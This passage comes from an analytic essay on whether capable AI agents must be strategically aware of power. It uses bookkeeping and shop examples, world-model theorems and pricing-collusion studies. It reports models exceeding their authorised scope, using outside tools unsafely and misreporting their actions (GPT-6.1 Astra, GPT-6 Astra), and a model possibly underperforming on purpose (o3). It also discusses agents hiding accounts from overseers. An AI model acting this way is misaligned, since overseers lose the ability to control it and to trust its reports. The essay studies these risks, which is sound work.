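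Myopic training therefore affects the two halves of Carlsmith's definition differently. It does little to stop a model from representing power, but it removes one important pressure to use that representation to plan against the overseer. Existing methods could help test whether removing that pressure is enough. Researchers could train one copy of a pretrained model on the outcomes of long projects and another on step-by-step approval. They could then use invented documents, as Højmark and colleagues did, to vary each copy's beliefs about who can cut its budget or shut it down, and see how much its plans changed.

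If the copy trained on outcomes changed its plans and the copy trained on approval did not, myopic training would be a way to keep an agent from using its strategic knowledge. If both changed equally, that would suggest that the link between knowledge and plans comes from pretraining and that a shorter reward horizon cannot break it. The comparison would mean little unless both copies were good at the projects, and no one has yet shown that approval alone can train an agent to that level on a long open-ended task.

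## Whether limiting tools and permissions limits awareness

A company that buys an AI agent usually can't control its training text or rewards, but it can decide which accounts and programs the agent connects to and what the agent may do with them. Security engineers have long followed the rule of least privilege, which gives a program only the permissions its job needs. If limiting permissions also limited what an agent understands, any buyer could get useful work from an AI that lacks strategic awareness, without anyone having to train a new model.

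### Actions, observations and training

A restriction can limit what an agent can do, what it can observe, or what it experienced in training. One decision often changes more than one of these. For example, an email account lets an agent both send and read messages.

Taking away an action after training does not change the model itself. Carlsmith gives the example of hiring a contractor, Bob, without giving him access to the company bank account. Bob can't spend the money, but he knows what it could buy. Carlsmith calls this kind of restriction controlling a system's options, and he treats it separately from controlling its capabilities, which for him includes keeping a system from becoming strategically aware.

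Limiting what an agent observes changes what it understands, but mostly about the particular case it is handling. An agent that never sees the accounts cannot know that this month's rent is overdue, but it still knows that landlords evict tenants who don't pay.

General knowledge of that sort comes from training, so only a restriction on training could remove it, as the filtering experiments did for medical knowledge. Developers could also restrict the tools an agent uses during training, which would limit what it is rewarded for predicting. But developers make these choices long before a buyer sets any permissions, and the buyer inherits whatever the model learned.

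### One bookkeeper with three sets of permissions

Suppose a catering company uses an AI agent as its bookkeeper. On 1 June the company has $50,000 in the bank. Its biggest customer, a hotel, owes it $40,000, due on the 20th. The company owes its suppliers $25,000, due on the 25th, including $12,000 to a fish wholesaler. Wages of $35,000 are due on the 28th. If the hotel pays on time, the company ends the month with $30,000. If the hotel doesn't pay until July, the company is $10,000 short on payday.

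The owner could connect the same agent, running on the same model, in three ways.

| Set-up | Questions about influence it could answer | Actions it could take |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only ledger | What happens to the wages if the hotel pays late? How much of the company's income comes from the hotel? What would another $10,000 change? | Report to the owner |
| Ledger and email | The same, and also: would the wholesaler wait two weeks? Does the hotel pay sooner after a reminder? Is the owner thinking of replacing the agent? | Report to the owner; write to customers, suppliers and staff |
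| Ledger, email and payments | Almost the same at first. Later: how do suppliers respond when the agent pays them early or late? | Report and write; make, delay or split payments |

From the ledger alone, the agent can form a simple model of the hotel's power over the company. It can learn very little about the company's power over the wholesaler, because the ledger records how much fish the company buys but not how much the wholesaler sells to others. Email might provide that information. If the wholesaler has written that trade is slow and that it is glad to have the orders, the agent can predict that it would accept payment in July. The company would then have $2,000 left after paying the wages, even with the hotel paying late.

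Like the drug company's AI, the agent could also learn from email that someone was deciding whether to keep it. It could then answer Carlsmith's question about being turned off with specifics about this company and owner, whereas the ledger alone would let it answer only in general terms.

Permission to make payments adds the most to what the agent can do and the least to what it knows, though over time the agent can learn from the results of its own actions. For example, the old records might show that the fish came on time in months when the company paid early. The wholesaler may favour prompt payers, or the company may have paid early in quiet months, when the wholesaler had few other deliveries. An agent that sets the payment dates can vary them to find out which explanation is right. It benefits only if it keeps notes or goes on learning, and Carlsmith points out that people may want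 systems that do, although a system with fixed parameters is easier to control.

If the owner let the agent read email but not send any, it would understand nearly as much as in the second set-up but have no more options than in the first. So in this example awareness depends on what the agent can read and what its model already knew, and only slightly on what it may do. An owner who wanted to limit awareness would have to limit what the agent can read, but without access to email it would not be much use for chasing late invoices.

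### Why awareness without options might be tolerable

The best-known argument for restricting an AI's actions does not depend on restricting its understanding. Karnofsky, then a director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made it in 2012 in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He thought the institute, a charity that worked on the risks of advanced AI, was neglecting the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". His example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores possible routes on things like distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver is free to ignore it.

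Karnofsky writes the difference between an agent and a tool as two short sets of instructions. Both first calculate which action would most increase some quantity, given existing data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool shows the user the action, its likely effects and the alternatives. Watson, the IBM program that competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could work either way, since it could speak its answer or just display its leading candidates with their scores. Karnofsky argues that a tool has no reason to trick anyone, because nothing in its instructions tells it to increase the quantity. He thinks programmers can separate the calculation from the execution in nearly all existing software. He suspects, without much confidence, that the same is true of intelligence in general.

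As with a program that only offers a manager options, the calculation takes the same knowledge whether a tool or an agent does it. To find the best way to have enough cash on payday, Karnofsky's tool would have to estimate whether the wholesaler would wait, just as his agent would.

Karnofsky does bring in a limit on observation when he answers an objection. Critics had told him that a tool would need to collect data to score its options, and that collecting data is already a way of acting in the world. He replied that a tool takes its data as fixed, perhaps with a few safe, pre-determined ways of getting more, and can tell the user what else would be useful to know. The bookkeeper with the read-only ledger would report that the month depends on the wholesaler's patience, and the owner would call the wholesaler. She could then decide how much of the conversation to enter into the system.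 This limits the agent's awareness a little, but only as long as the owner is willing to make the calls and keep the answers to herself.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue more generally for control from outside in *AI as Normal Technology*. They describe AI as a tool that people "can and should remain in control of", and expect controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs. In a follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that many limits on the power of AI systems are, and should be, external to the systems, so that an AI could not overcome them by improving its own design. In medicine, for example, doctors use AI to transcribe notes and sometimes to get a second opinion, but malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation discourage them from handing over their decisions, however much the AI knows about hospitals.

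Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone can withhold capabilities for long. In *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (2026), a Knight First Amendment Institute essay on misuse, they argue that adversaries, especially states, can match the most advanced systems within months. They expect limits on how people use AI to hold up better. They say that control without alignment, meaning control that does not rely on the AI having the right goals, is possible and "doesn't even seem particularly hard". On this view, it hardly matters if the bookkeeper knows exactly what would lead the owner to replace it, as long as it can only write a report for her. They acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems come to improve themselves.

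Narayanan and Kapoor are arguing about what a strategically aware system could do. If they are right, much of the worry about strategic awareness goes away, but their argument doesn't undermine the claim that competent systems have it.

### What a restricted agent still has to know

Carlsmith says that even a system that can only answer questions may qualify as an agentic planner, provided that it chooses its answers to promote its objectives. If the bookkeeper recommends delaying the wholesaler's payment because that is the correct answer to the owner's question, it is a tool in Karnofsky's sense. If it recommends the delay to get the owner to delay the payment, it is planning, and its model of the owner is part of the plan. Its report and its permissions could be identical in both cases.

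Karnofsky tried to exclude the second case by distinguishing tools from "oracles", which he described as AIs with goals that people confine to answering questions. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky did not accept the label "tool" and called Karnofsky's tools "planning Oracles".

Requiring a person's final approval also does little once approval becomes a formality, as it might for a manager with 300 decisions a day. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises this concern about Narayanan's own picture of the future. Its author reads him as expecting AI to take over most of the decisions of an executive like Apple's Tim Cook, though the author worries about having misunderstood him. An AI in that position would shape a company's strategy even without permission to carry out any of it.

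Limiting permissions can even add to what an agent needs to understand. Suppose the owner lets the bookkeeper make payments but wants to approve anything over $5,000. The wages are due on the 28th, and she flies to a wedding on the 26th. An agent that ignored the limit would submit the wages on the 28th, the bank would hold the payment, and the staff would not be paid until she landed. A competent agent would ask for her approval by the 25th. To do this, it has to know what it can do alone, who can authorise more, and when she is available. This knowledge is a small model of its own power and of the person who has more. It resembles Carlsmith's question about what a system could do with more computing power, except that the resource here is spending authority.

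A fixed rule, such as asking three days ahead for any large payment, would work for the wages. It would not help when a supplier wants $6,000 by the evening and the owner is on the plane. The read-only bookkeeper doesn't have this problem because it only reports. Agents most need to understand their own limits when owners trust them with some authority but not all of it, and anyone who lets an AI run part of a business is likely to want such an agent.

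Carlsmith considers influencing a system's incentives as well as its options. An AI that could lie might not if it knew that people would catch it and that getting caught would set back its objectives. But the threat only works if the AI can foresee those consequences. A developer who relies on such penalties therefore needs the AI to have some of the awareness that others would like to prevent.

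### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra the following month. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model tended to exceed its authority without checking back, and sometimes did not accurately disclose its actions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI had built the model to handle difficult jobs from start to finish with little human involvement.

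Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was less prone to stop before a task was complete, but would sometimes turn to outside tools or services even when that could be unsafe. Jain said it was hard to get an agent to push through obstacles while staying within its permitted scope.

These tests are good evidence that telling an agent its limits does not guarantee that it will keep to them, but much weaker evidence about limits that software enforces. The reports describe a model that failed to ask first, whereas a bookkeeper with no payment function cannot pay anyone, however persistent it is. But in open-ended work many limits depend on the agent's judgement, because nobody can turn all of them into settings. The owner can switch the bookkeeper's email on or off, but no setting lets it ask the wholesaler for two more weeks while stopping it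 from promising a year of orders in return. The agent has to work out that she authorised the request and not the promise.

The reports do not show whether GPT-6.1 Astra misjudged what its users had authorised or knowingly went beyond it. When Britain's AI Security Institute tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra in simulations, without OpenAI's standard safeguards, the model sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and took it anyway, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. The institute cautioned that the model may have behaved differently because it knew it was in a simulation.

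The inaccurate reporting matters for tool AI because a tool's safety depends on the accuracy of what it tells its user. Google Maps follows steps its programmers wrote, but a company that wanted a report-only assistant today would probably start with a general model already trained on long tasks and then remove its tools. If that training had taught the model to describe unfinished work as finished, an AI bookkeeper that can only read the ledger could give the catering company's owner the same false reports. OpenAI had not published any test of that case, and it was still planning to investigate why the new model had become worse at staying within its limits.

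## What the theorems on world models prove

Several of the replies depend on a system doing open-ended work while knowing less about the world than a person in the same job. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks went further, arguing that the world is its own best model, so intelligent behaviour could come entirely from an agent reacting to what it senses. If he was right, the necessity claim is false. Other researchers have tried to prove mathematically that a capable agent needs a model.

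The best-known attempt is the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970. It is usually taken to prove that anything able to control a system must be a model of that system. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argue that it proves much less. Under several strong assumptions, a controller that makes its environment as predictable as possible must respond to each situation in one fixed way, and in the theorem, that fixed response is the model. The response could be the same in every situation, so a shop that orders 50 candles every Monday, regardless of its stock, could count as a model of its own trade. Richens and colleagues aim to prove a less ambiguous result.

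### How a choice between goals reveals a prediction

In the theorems, an environment is a finite set of states, such as "shelf empty" and "shelf full", and a set of at least two actions. Each action taken in a given state has a probability P of leading to each possible next state. A world model here is an approximation of all these probabilities with limited error. The theorems assume that the agent can see the current state, that the probabilities never change, and that some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other.

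The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals are sequences of these, and a goal can also offer a choice between sequences. The *depth* n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. It should look for an engineer if the repair is difficult, and try the repair if engineers are hard to find.

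An agent has a *failure rate* δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any agent could have. For example, if the best possible agent achieves a goal 60% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it at least 54% of the time.

The proof uses goals that amount to bets. Suppose a candle maker delivers on time with probability 0.7, and the agent has to place ten orders. With its first action, the agent bets either that at most k deliveries will arrive on time or that more than k will. It cannot influence the deliveries after that, so it can only try to pick the likelier side. When k is 6, a good agent picks "more than six", which succeeds 65% of the time. When k is 7, it switches to "at most seven", which succeeds 62% of the time. Someone who sees the agent switch at seven can infer that about seven in ten deliveries arrive on time,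 even if they know nothing else about the candle maker.

A worse agent gives a less precise answer. With δ = 0.1, the agent in this example can still switch only at seven, but with δ = 0.5 it could switch at six, seven or eight.

Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome reconstructs the whole world model from the agent's choices, so whatever produces those choices must contain that information. Richens and colleagues prove this without assuming anything about how the agent works inside or how its developers trained it. The result would apply to Carlsmith's modular chief executive if the four systems together chose well enough.

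### How accurate the model must be

Theorem 1 limits how far the reconstructed probability can be from the true probability P:

error ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With δ = 0.1, the limit works out as follows.

| True probability | Depth 10 | Depth 100 | Depth 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.075 | 0.024 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.045 | 0.014 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.005 |

An agent that can handle only goals of depth 10 might mistake an even chance for one in four. At depth 100, its estimate of an even chance must be within about 7 percentage points. Greater depth can also offset a lower success rate. An agent with δ = 0.9, which may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, must still estimate an even chance to within about 7 points if it meets that standard up to depth 1,000.

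In the last row, the limit at depth 100 is larger than the probability itself, so an agent could treat a one-in-a-hundred event as impossible and still satisfy the theorem. Richens and colleagues confirm that an agent with a limited depth or any failure rate above zero need not learn some unlikely transitions, and their procedure records very small probabilities as zero. At δ = 0.1, guaranteeing an estimate that is off by no more than half the true probability requires a depth of about 880 for a one-in-a-hundred event and nearly 9,000 for a one-in-a-thousand event.

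Many of the events that matter for power are rare, such as a shop's AI manager being shut down or gaining control of a supplier. The theorem therefore allows a competent manager to have no model of either event. But P is the probability of an outcome *given* the state and the action. Owners may rarely close a shop and still be almost certain to close one that has stopped paying its rent. A manager that does well on goals involving unpaid rent would have to represent that probability, even if it seldom misses a payment.

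The theorem does not cover permanent shutdown. Its proof requires the agent to return to the same state many times to repeat its bet, so every state must be reachable from every other. An AI that its owners have deleted cannot go back to running the shop, and a bankrupt company may not recover either. The theorem can cover a shutdown that ends with a restart, but people who write about AI risk worry most about the permanent kind.

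### Agents that look only one step ahead

Theorem 1 gives no useful limit for goals of depth 1. In Theorem 2, Richens and colleagues prove that this is a fact about short-sighted agents rather than a weakness of the proof. If an agent makes the best possible choice whenever it must achieve a goal immediately after its next action, its choices place no limit on any transition probability, which could be anything from 0 to 1.

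This is because such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work. Suppose the catering company's bookkeeper has to cover this month's wages. The wholesaler would accept late payment with probability 0.8, and the bank would grant a loan with probability 0.6. The bookkeeper should ask the wholesaler, and should do the same if the probabilities were 0.2 and 0.1. In the proof, Richens and colleagues imagine an environment in which every action has the same effect. Every choice is then optimal, so the agent's choices cannot rule out any such environment, whatever its probabilities.

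This changes when the bookkeeper plans further ahead. Suppose the loan would cover three months of wages, while the other plan depends on the wholesaler accepting late payment three months in a row. If the wholesaler's decisions are independent, the chance of that is 0.8³, or about 0.51, so the loan is the better choice. A bookkeeper that knew only that the wholesaler was more reliable than the bank would choose badly. It needs to know the probabilities themselves, and to know them more precisely as its plans get longer.

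Theorem 2 shows that short-sighted agents can be competent without a world model, though they may still have one. It doesn't cover agents trained with MONA, because the overseer considers later consequences when approving each step.

### Testing and extending the result

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes in each state. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random actions, with ten agents for each number of steps, then reconstructed the outcome probabilities from the agents' choices.

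For agents with 500 steps of experience, the average error was 0.17 for goals of depth 10 and still about 0.16 at depth 600. For agents with 10,000 steps, it fell from 0.066 to 0.031, with most of the improvement coming by depth 50. Longer goals cannot reveal knowledge that an agent doesn't have. In 10,000 steps, an agent would try each action in each state about 100 times, and an estimate of a one-in-five probability based on 100 tries is typically off by about 0.03. The procedure therefore probably recovered nearly everything the agents knew.

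Every group of agents failed completely at some goals, so none met the condition of Theorem 1. The reconstruction still worked because their average failure rate was low. This is encouraging for applying the idea to real agents, which are often excellent at some jobs and hopeless at others. However, the researchers had built these agents to learn a world model and plan with it. The experiment shows that an existing world model can be recovered from an agent's choices, but not that an agent built without one would develop it.

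Theorem 1 also assumes that the agent never randomises and that it fully observes the current state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops both assumptions. For agents that randomise, the result requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that flips a coin between the two sides of every bet always does at least half as well as the best agent, yet its choices reveal nothing about the environment. The limit on the error is also looser, rising from 0.075 to about 0.12 for a transition probability of one half, δ = 0.1 and a depth of about 100.

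Cifuentes also shows that much simpler bets are enough. In the candle example, "at most seven of ten on time" covers 968 sequences of on-time and late deliveries. Each of his goals allows only two, such as three on-time deliveries in a row or one late delivery. If the true probability of an on-time delivery is 0.7, the best agent prefers three on-time deliveries (a 34% chance) to one late one (30%), but prefers one late delivery to four on-time ones (24%). From these two choices alone, an observer can infer that the probability is between 0.68 and 0.72.

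Cifuentes proves that the theorem still holds for agents that can't see everything, even if every state looks the same to them, because the goals refer to the true states. The agent only needs to know which side of its opening bet is likelier. After betting, it can do no better than move at random until it happens to pass through the right states, and it may achieve the goal without ever finding out that it has.

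Cifuentes acknowledges that the result fails if the goals refer only to what the agent observes. If everything looks the same to the agent, it can be optimal without knowing any of the probabilities. He adds that a penalty for taking too long might also make the result false, since wandering at random is slow. Both points limit what the extension can show about business. An employer usually sets goals in terms of things someone can observe, like the bank balance, and an agent running a shop on a three-year lease has no time to wander at random.

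Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, handles hidden facts differently. His agent bets on what it will observe after a given series of actions. He proves that an agent that does well on average must remember whatever parts of its past affect the bets. Suppose the wholesaler accepts late payment 90% of the time after writing that trade is slow, but 20% of the time after writing that it is busy. If both messages are equally common, an agent that forgets which one it received can predict the wholesaler's answer correctly at most 55% of the time, while one that remembers can be right 85% of the time. Any agent that comes close to 85% must somehow distinguish the two cases, though it need not have a theory of the wholesaler's finances.

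Nayebi also requires only a low *average* failure rate, which suits the uneven agents in the experiment. For his randomising agents, the evidence comes mostly from lopsided bets. If one side of a bet succeeds 75% of the time and the other 25%, an agent that does 10% worse than the best possible agent picks the wrong side 15% of the time. If the chances are 55% and 45%, an agent with the same shortfall could pick the wrong side more than half the time.

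### From a world model to a model of power

The theorems support the second step of the argument for strategic awareness, that success at open-ended tasks requires a model of how one's own actions change things. They also hold for every possible design, as the necessity claim requires. But the step to power depends on what the environment contains and which goals the agent can achieve. Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that a world model does not have to capture every aspect of an environment.

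Suppose someone describes the shop's environment using only its cash and whether it is open. The owners close the shop for a month with probability 0.3 whenever it misses the rent. An agent that meets the conditions of Theorem 1 would represent the link between unpaid rent and closure, but its model would not include the owners. This would suit developers who want a task-scoped model. The agent could partly answer Carlsmith's question about being turned off, since it could predict when closure would happen. But without the owners in its model, it could not predict what would happen if it hid the accounts from them.

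This description works only if the owners react to nothing except the cash. If they also react to how honest last month's report was, the same amount of cash leads to different chances of closure, and the theorem no longer applies unless the description includes the owners' trust in the manager. Developers can therefore leave the overseer out of the environment only if the agent's actions affect the overseer's behaviour solely through the listed states. In a real business that is unlikely to be true for long.

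Including the owners is still not enough, because the proof also depends on the goals. To conclude that the agent can estimate how often the owners approve a larger budget, we have to assume that it does well on goals that depend on those approvals. Nayebi makes the general point that no theorem of this kind can force an agent to distinguish between states that are "never tested by the goals". The theorems therefore cannot show that an agent models its overseers unless we assume that it is good at tasks in which the overseers matter.

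A shop manager also has one broad goal, to turn a profit, whereas Richens and colleagues assume competence at a large family of goals. For a single goal, an agent may need only the right action in each situation it meets. But over a year a broad goal involves many smaller ones, many of which can be met in different ways, like the bookkeeper's choice between the wholesaler and the bank. An agent that makes such choices well over long periods probably has fairly accurate estimates of how suppliers, customers and lenders respond to it. It would also have some estimates of its owners, such as whether they would help in a bad month, but ordinary trade would not test whether it could keep running against their wishes.

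The world outside the shop also changes, whereas the theorems assume an unchanging environment. Richens and colleagues discuss an earlier proof that agents able to adapt to enough changes in their environment must have learned what causes what. They show that such adaptation requires strictly more knowledge than achieving many goals in an unchanging environment. A manager that copes with a new landlord, a new tax and the loss of its main supplier would therefore need to know more than Theorem 1 requires. This favours the necessity claim, but again only for the things the changes affect.

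The theorems also leave open whether the agent uses its model. Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) prove that the agent's choices encode a world model, and they say explicitly that this does not show that the agent plans with it. In principle, the agent could be an enormous table listing the right action for every goal and every history. They published the work in conference proceedings as *General agents need world models*, but a later version replaces "need" with "contain", which is closer to what they prove.

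This gap matters less because Carlsmith's standard is behavioural. A table that chose well for every goal, including goals about money and overseers, would behave like a planner with an accurate model of both, so he would count it as one. What an agent's goals cover is therefore a bigger problem for the argument than whether the agent plans.

Richens and colleagues also observe that an accurate world model can serve any objective, including ones the agent never trained on, which gives the byproduct claim some support. An agent that learned its model for one set of tasks could in principle use it for others. They suggest that this may explain why AI models develop abilities that nobody trained them to have. It also gives some support to Yudkowsky's analogy of the red and blue cars. But the model has to cover what the new objective depends on. An agent that wanted to avoid being replaced might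 benefit a lot from a model of how the owners respond to bad news, but not from a precise model of candle deliveries.

Most current agents are built on language models, but that doesn't guarantee that they meet the theorems' conditions. Zhu cautions that a model can predict plausible text without accurately predicting the effects of actions, particularly in unfamiliar situations or over long periods. For example, a model may know that companies replace poor managers but misjudge when its own company would do so.

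The betting procedure could help to measure this. Researchers could have an AI shop manager choose between two goals, such as getting at most k of its next ten budget requests approved or getting more than k, and vary k to see where its choice switches. They would need only the AI's choices, not its parameters. If the switch came close to the true approval rate, the manager's choices would depend on a good estimate of its overseer's behaviour, which is stronger evidence than a fluent answer to a question about shutdown. A switch far from that rate would be harder to interpret. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent with a good model can still choose badly because of planning errors, and OpenAI's tests of o3 suggest that a model may also do badly on purpose when a high score would count against it.

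## Predicting other actors and knowing one's own leverage

The theorems on world models cover other people only where an agent's goals depend on them, as they usually do in business. A more direct argument is that an agent managing a business can choose well among its actions only if it can predict how a supplier, customer or owner would respond to each one. Together, those predictions already describe the agent's leverage.

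### How predictions contain leverage

A gift shop wants its candle maker to deliver a week early, in time for Christmas, which would bring in an extra $500. The manager is considering four actions.

| Action | Chance that she delivers early | Cost | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 20% | $0 | $100 |
| Ask politely | 30% | $0 | $150 |
| Pay her last invoice early | 70% | $100 | $250 |
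| Threaten to drop her order | 60% | $175 in lost goodwill | $125 |

The best choice is to pay her early. The manager's leverage over this response is the highest probability in the table minus the lowest, or 50 percentage points. For any response r, and all the actions a that an agent can take,

leverage over r = max P(r | a) − min P(r | a).

This extends a measure that the political scientist Robert Dahl proposed in *The Concept of Power*. Dahl defines the amount of one person's power over another as the probability of a response if the first person does something, minus its probability if they don't. If the Senate would raise taxes with probability 0.4 after a televised appeal by the president, and 0.1 without one, the appeal gives him a power of 0.3. Dahl also imagines a student, Jones, who has a one-in-a-hundred chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request from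 his professor doesn't change that chance, so it gives the professor no power over Jones. A threat to fail him raises the chance to 99 in a hundred, which gives the professor a power of 0.98.

If every action were free, a manager would not need to know such differences, and neither do the short-sighted agents in Richens and colleagues' second theorem. But most actions cost something. Paying the candle maker early raises the chance of early delivery by 40 percentage points compared with a polite request, which is worth $200. The manager should pay early if this costs less than $200 and just ask if it costs more. A manager that gets this right at every cost must have a good estimate of the 40-point difference, and an observer could find that estimate by raising the cost until the manager stopped paying early.

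The bottom of the range matters less, because the manager can choose well without knowing exactly how unlikely early delivery would be if nobody asked for it. Good choices therefore require a fair amount of knowledge about leverage, but not all of it.

### What the predictions leave out

The table covers only the actions the manager considers. It omits offering the candle maker a two-year contract, which might have secured early delivery with near certainty. Adding rows can widen the range but never narrow it, so a manager that correctly predicts the results of a short list of actions can underestimate its leverage but not overestimate it.

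The same is true of leverage over an overseer. A shop's AI manager might predict very well how the owners respond to honest reports of good and bad months, and so know how much leverage those reports give it. If it has never considered hiding the accounts, it has no estimate of what that would achieve. But a manager built on a general language model could probably produce that estimate as soon as the option came up, which is close to Yudkowsky's point about blue cars.

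The predictions also need not represent leverage *as* power. Dahl distinguishes the amount of someone's power from its base, the resources it rests on. A president's power over a senator may rest on jobs he can hand out, his veto or his popularity with voters. The manager's table gives only amounts. It includes the 60% chance that a threat would work, but not the reason, which is that the shop buys half of the candle maker's output. A manager with only the table could not predict what would happen if the candle maker found another large customer or the shop doubled its orders.

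Carlsmith defines strategic awareness in terms of what gaining or keeping power would bring about, so it requires some knowledge of what that power rests on. If suppliers and customers never changed, a manager could predict their responses without this knowledge, and the argument from prediction would not show that it has strategic awareness. In a business that lasts for years they do change, and a manager that understands why its threats and favours work can adjust its predictions without learning each new case from scratch.

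Dahl adds that power over different kinds of response can't be compared on a single scale. He could get ten students to attend an exam on a Friday afternoon, and the New Haven police could stop about half of the students who parked near his office from overstaying, but he thought any answer to who had more power would be arbitrary. Similarly, a manager could know its leverage over every supplier without any idea of how powerful the shop is overall. This is only a small problem for the argument, because each of Carlsmith's test questions is about one particular matter.

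Some agents have no leverage to model. When a wheat farmer with a few fields decides whether to sell this week, his choice doesn't affect the market price or how buyers behave. He is like Dahl's man on a street corner who commands drivers to keep to the right, which they would have done anyway. The farmer can still profit from predicting the price. An agent also doesn't always need to predict its opponent, since in some two-player games an equilibrium strategy protects it whatever the opponent does.

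### Two firms setting prices

How much an agent gains by modelling its effect on others depends on the situation. Two firms sell similar products that cost $1 each to make. A firm that charges p while its rival charges r sells 10 − 2p + r units a month, so its monthly profit is

(p − 1)(10 − 2p + r).

If the firm takes the rival's price as given, its best price is 3 + r/4. When both firms follow this rule, each ends up charging $4 and earning $18. Neither needs to think about influencing the other, and each only has to keep adjusting its own price until no further change raises its profit.

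If one firm sets its price first and knows that the rival will follow the rule, it can predict that each dollar it adds to its own price will raise the rival's by 25 cents. Substituting the rival's reaction into the formula gives a profit of (p − 1)(13 − 1.75p), which is highest when p is about $4.21. The leader then earns about $18.08, less than half a percent more than before. The rival charges about $4.05 and earns $18.65, so it gains more than the leader does.

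If the two firms set the price that maximizes their combined profit, they charge $5.50 and earn $20.25 each, 12.5% more than at $4. But either firm could then cut its price.

| Situation | Firm's price | Rival's price | Firm's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each takes the other's price as given | $4.00 | $4.00 | $18.00 | $18.00 |
| The firm leads and the rival reacts | $4.21 | $4.05 | $18.08 | $18.65 |
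| Joint pricing | $5.50 | $5.50 | $20.25 | $20.25 |
| The firm undercuts the joint price | $4.38 | $5.50 | $22.78 | $15.19 |

A firm that looks only at this month will undercut, but its long-run profit depends on how the rival responds. If the rival charges $4 from then on, a firm that undercuts in the first of ten months earns $22.78 + 9 × $18, or about $185, while a firm that keeps to the joint price earns $202.50. With no fixed end date, keeping to the joint price is more profitable as long as the firm values next month's profit at 53% or more of this month's.

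The price leader moves its rival's price by only 5 cents. But when the rival remembers and retaliates, the firm's price this month determines whether the rival charges $5.50 or $4 next month. Overlooking that $1.50 of leverage costs the firm $2.25 a month. The exact figures depend on the demand formula, but modelling one's influence seems to matter most in long relationships. A shop has many of these, with its landlord, staff, regular suppliers and rivals.

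### Algorithms that raise prices without a model of the rival

Simple learning programs can reach high prices without representing a rival's reactions. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put two such programs in a simulated market. The programs used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of how much long-run profit to expect from each price in each situation. There were 15 possible prices, and a situation was defined by the two prices charged last time, so each table had 3,375 entries. After each round, a program adjusted one entry using the profit it had just made and the value of the situation it had reached. It treated the rival's last price as part of the situation, just like its own last price.

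Across the settings tested, the programs gained on average between 70% and 90% of the extra profit available from moving from competitive prices to a perfect monopoly. In the main setting, the share was 85% with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four. Programs that had no memory of past prices or were very short-sighted made only modest gains. This fits the two-firm example, in which high prices last only if firms remember and care about the future.

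Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price too, and both usually returned to the old prices within five to seven rounds. The forced cut lost money in more than 95% of cases. The researchers concluded that the programs had learned to punish each other for undercutting. If so, a table of numbers would behave much as if it contained a small model of leverage, and Carlsmith's behavioural standard might count the table as having one.

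Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, tested this conclusion on 1,024 newly trained pairs. They confirmed the high prices and the response to a price cut. But when they forced a program to *raise* its price, its partner responded with the same kind of price war in 960 of the pairs. They also matched each program with a scripted rival that charged a high price until the program undercut it, then charged the competitive price forever. Within four rounds, 77% of the programs undercut the rival and permanently lost a profitable arrangement.

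The high prices also depended on the partner. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price, programs scored 0.67 with the partner they had trained with and 0.13 with a partner from a different training run. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also calculated the best possible plan against each program's own partner. The programs had never tried this plan, which would have earned 17.5% more on average. For five pairs trained using Calvano and colleagues' own stopping rule, the gain was still 10.4%.

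A theoretical paper, *Learning to Charge More* (2025), proves that under certain conditions Q-learning firms end up following a punishment rule in which they charge the high price until one of them deviates, and then the competitive price forever. Calvano and colleagues never saw that rule in their simulations. Claims about what such programs learn therefore depend on the training conditions.

These programs are an exception to the idea that profitable coordination requires a model of the other side. But in one typical setting they took an average of 850,000 rounds to settle, or about 2,300 years for a shop that changes its prices once a day. Calvano and colleagues note that prices start to rise much earlier. Even so, a program that cannot cope with a new rival is poorly suited to running a business whose rivals come and go.

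### Language models and price wars

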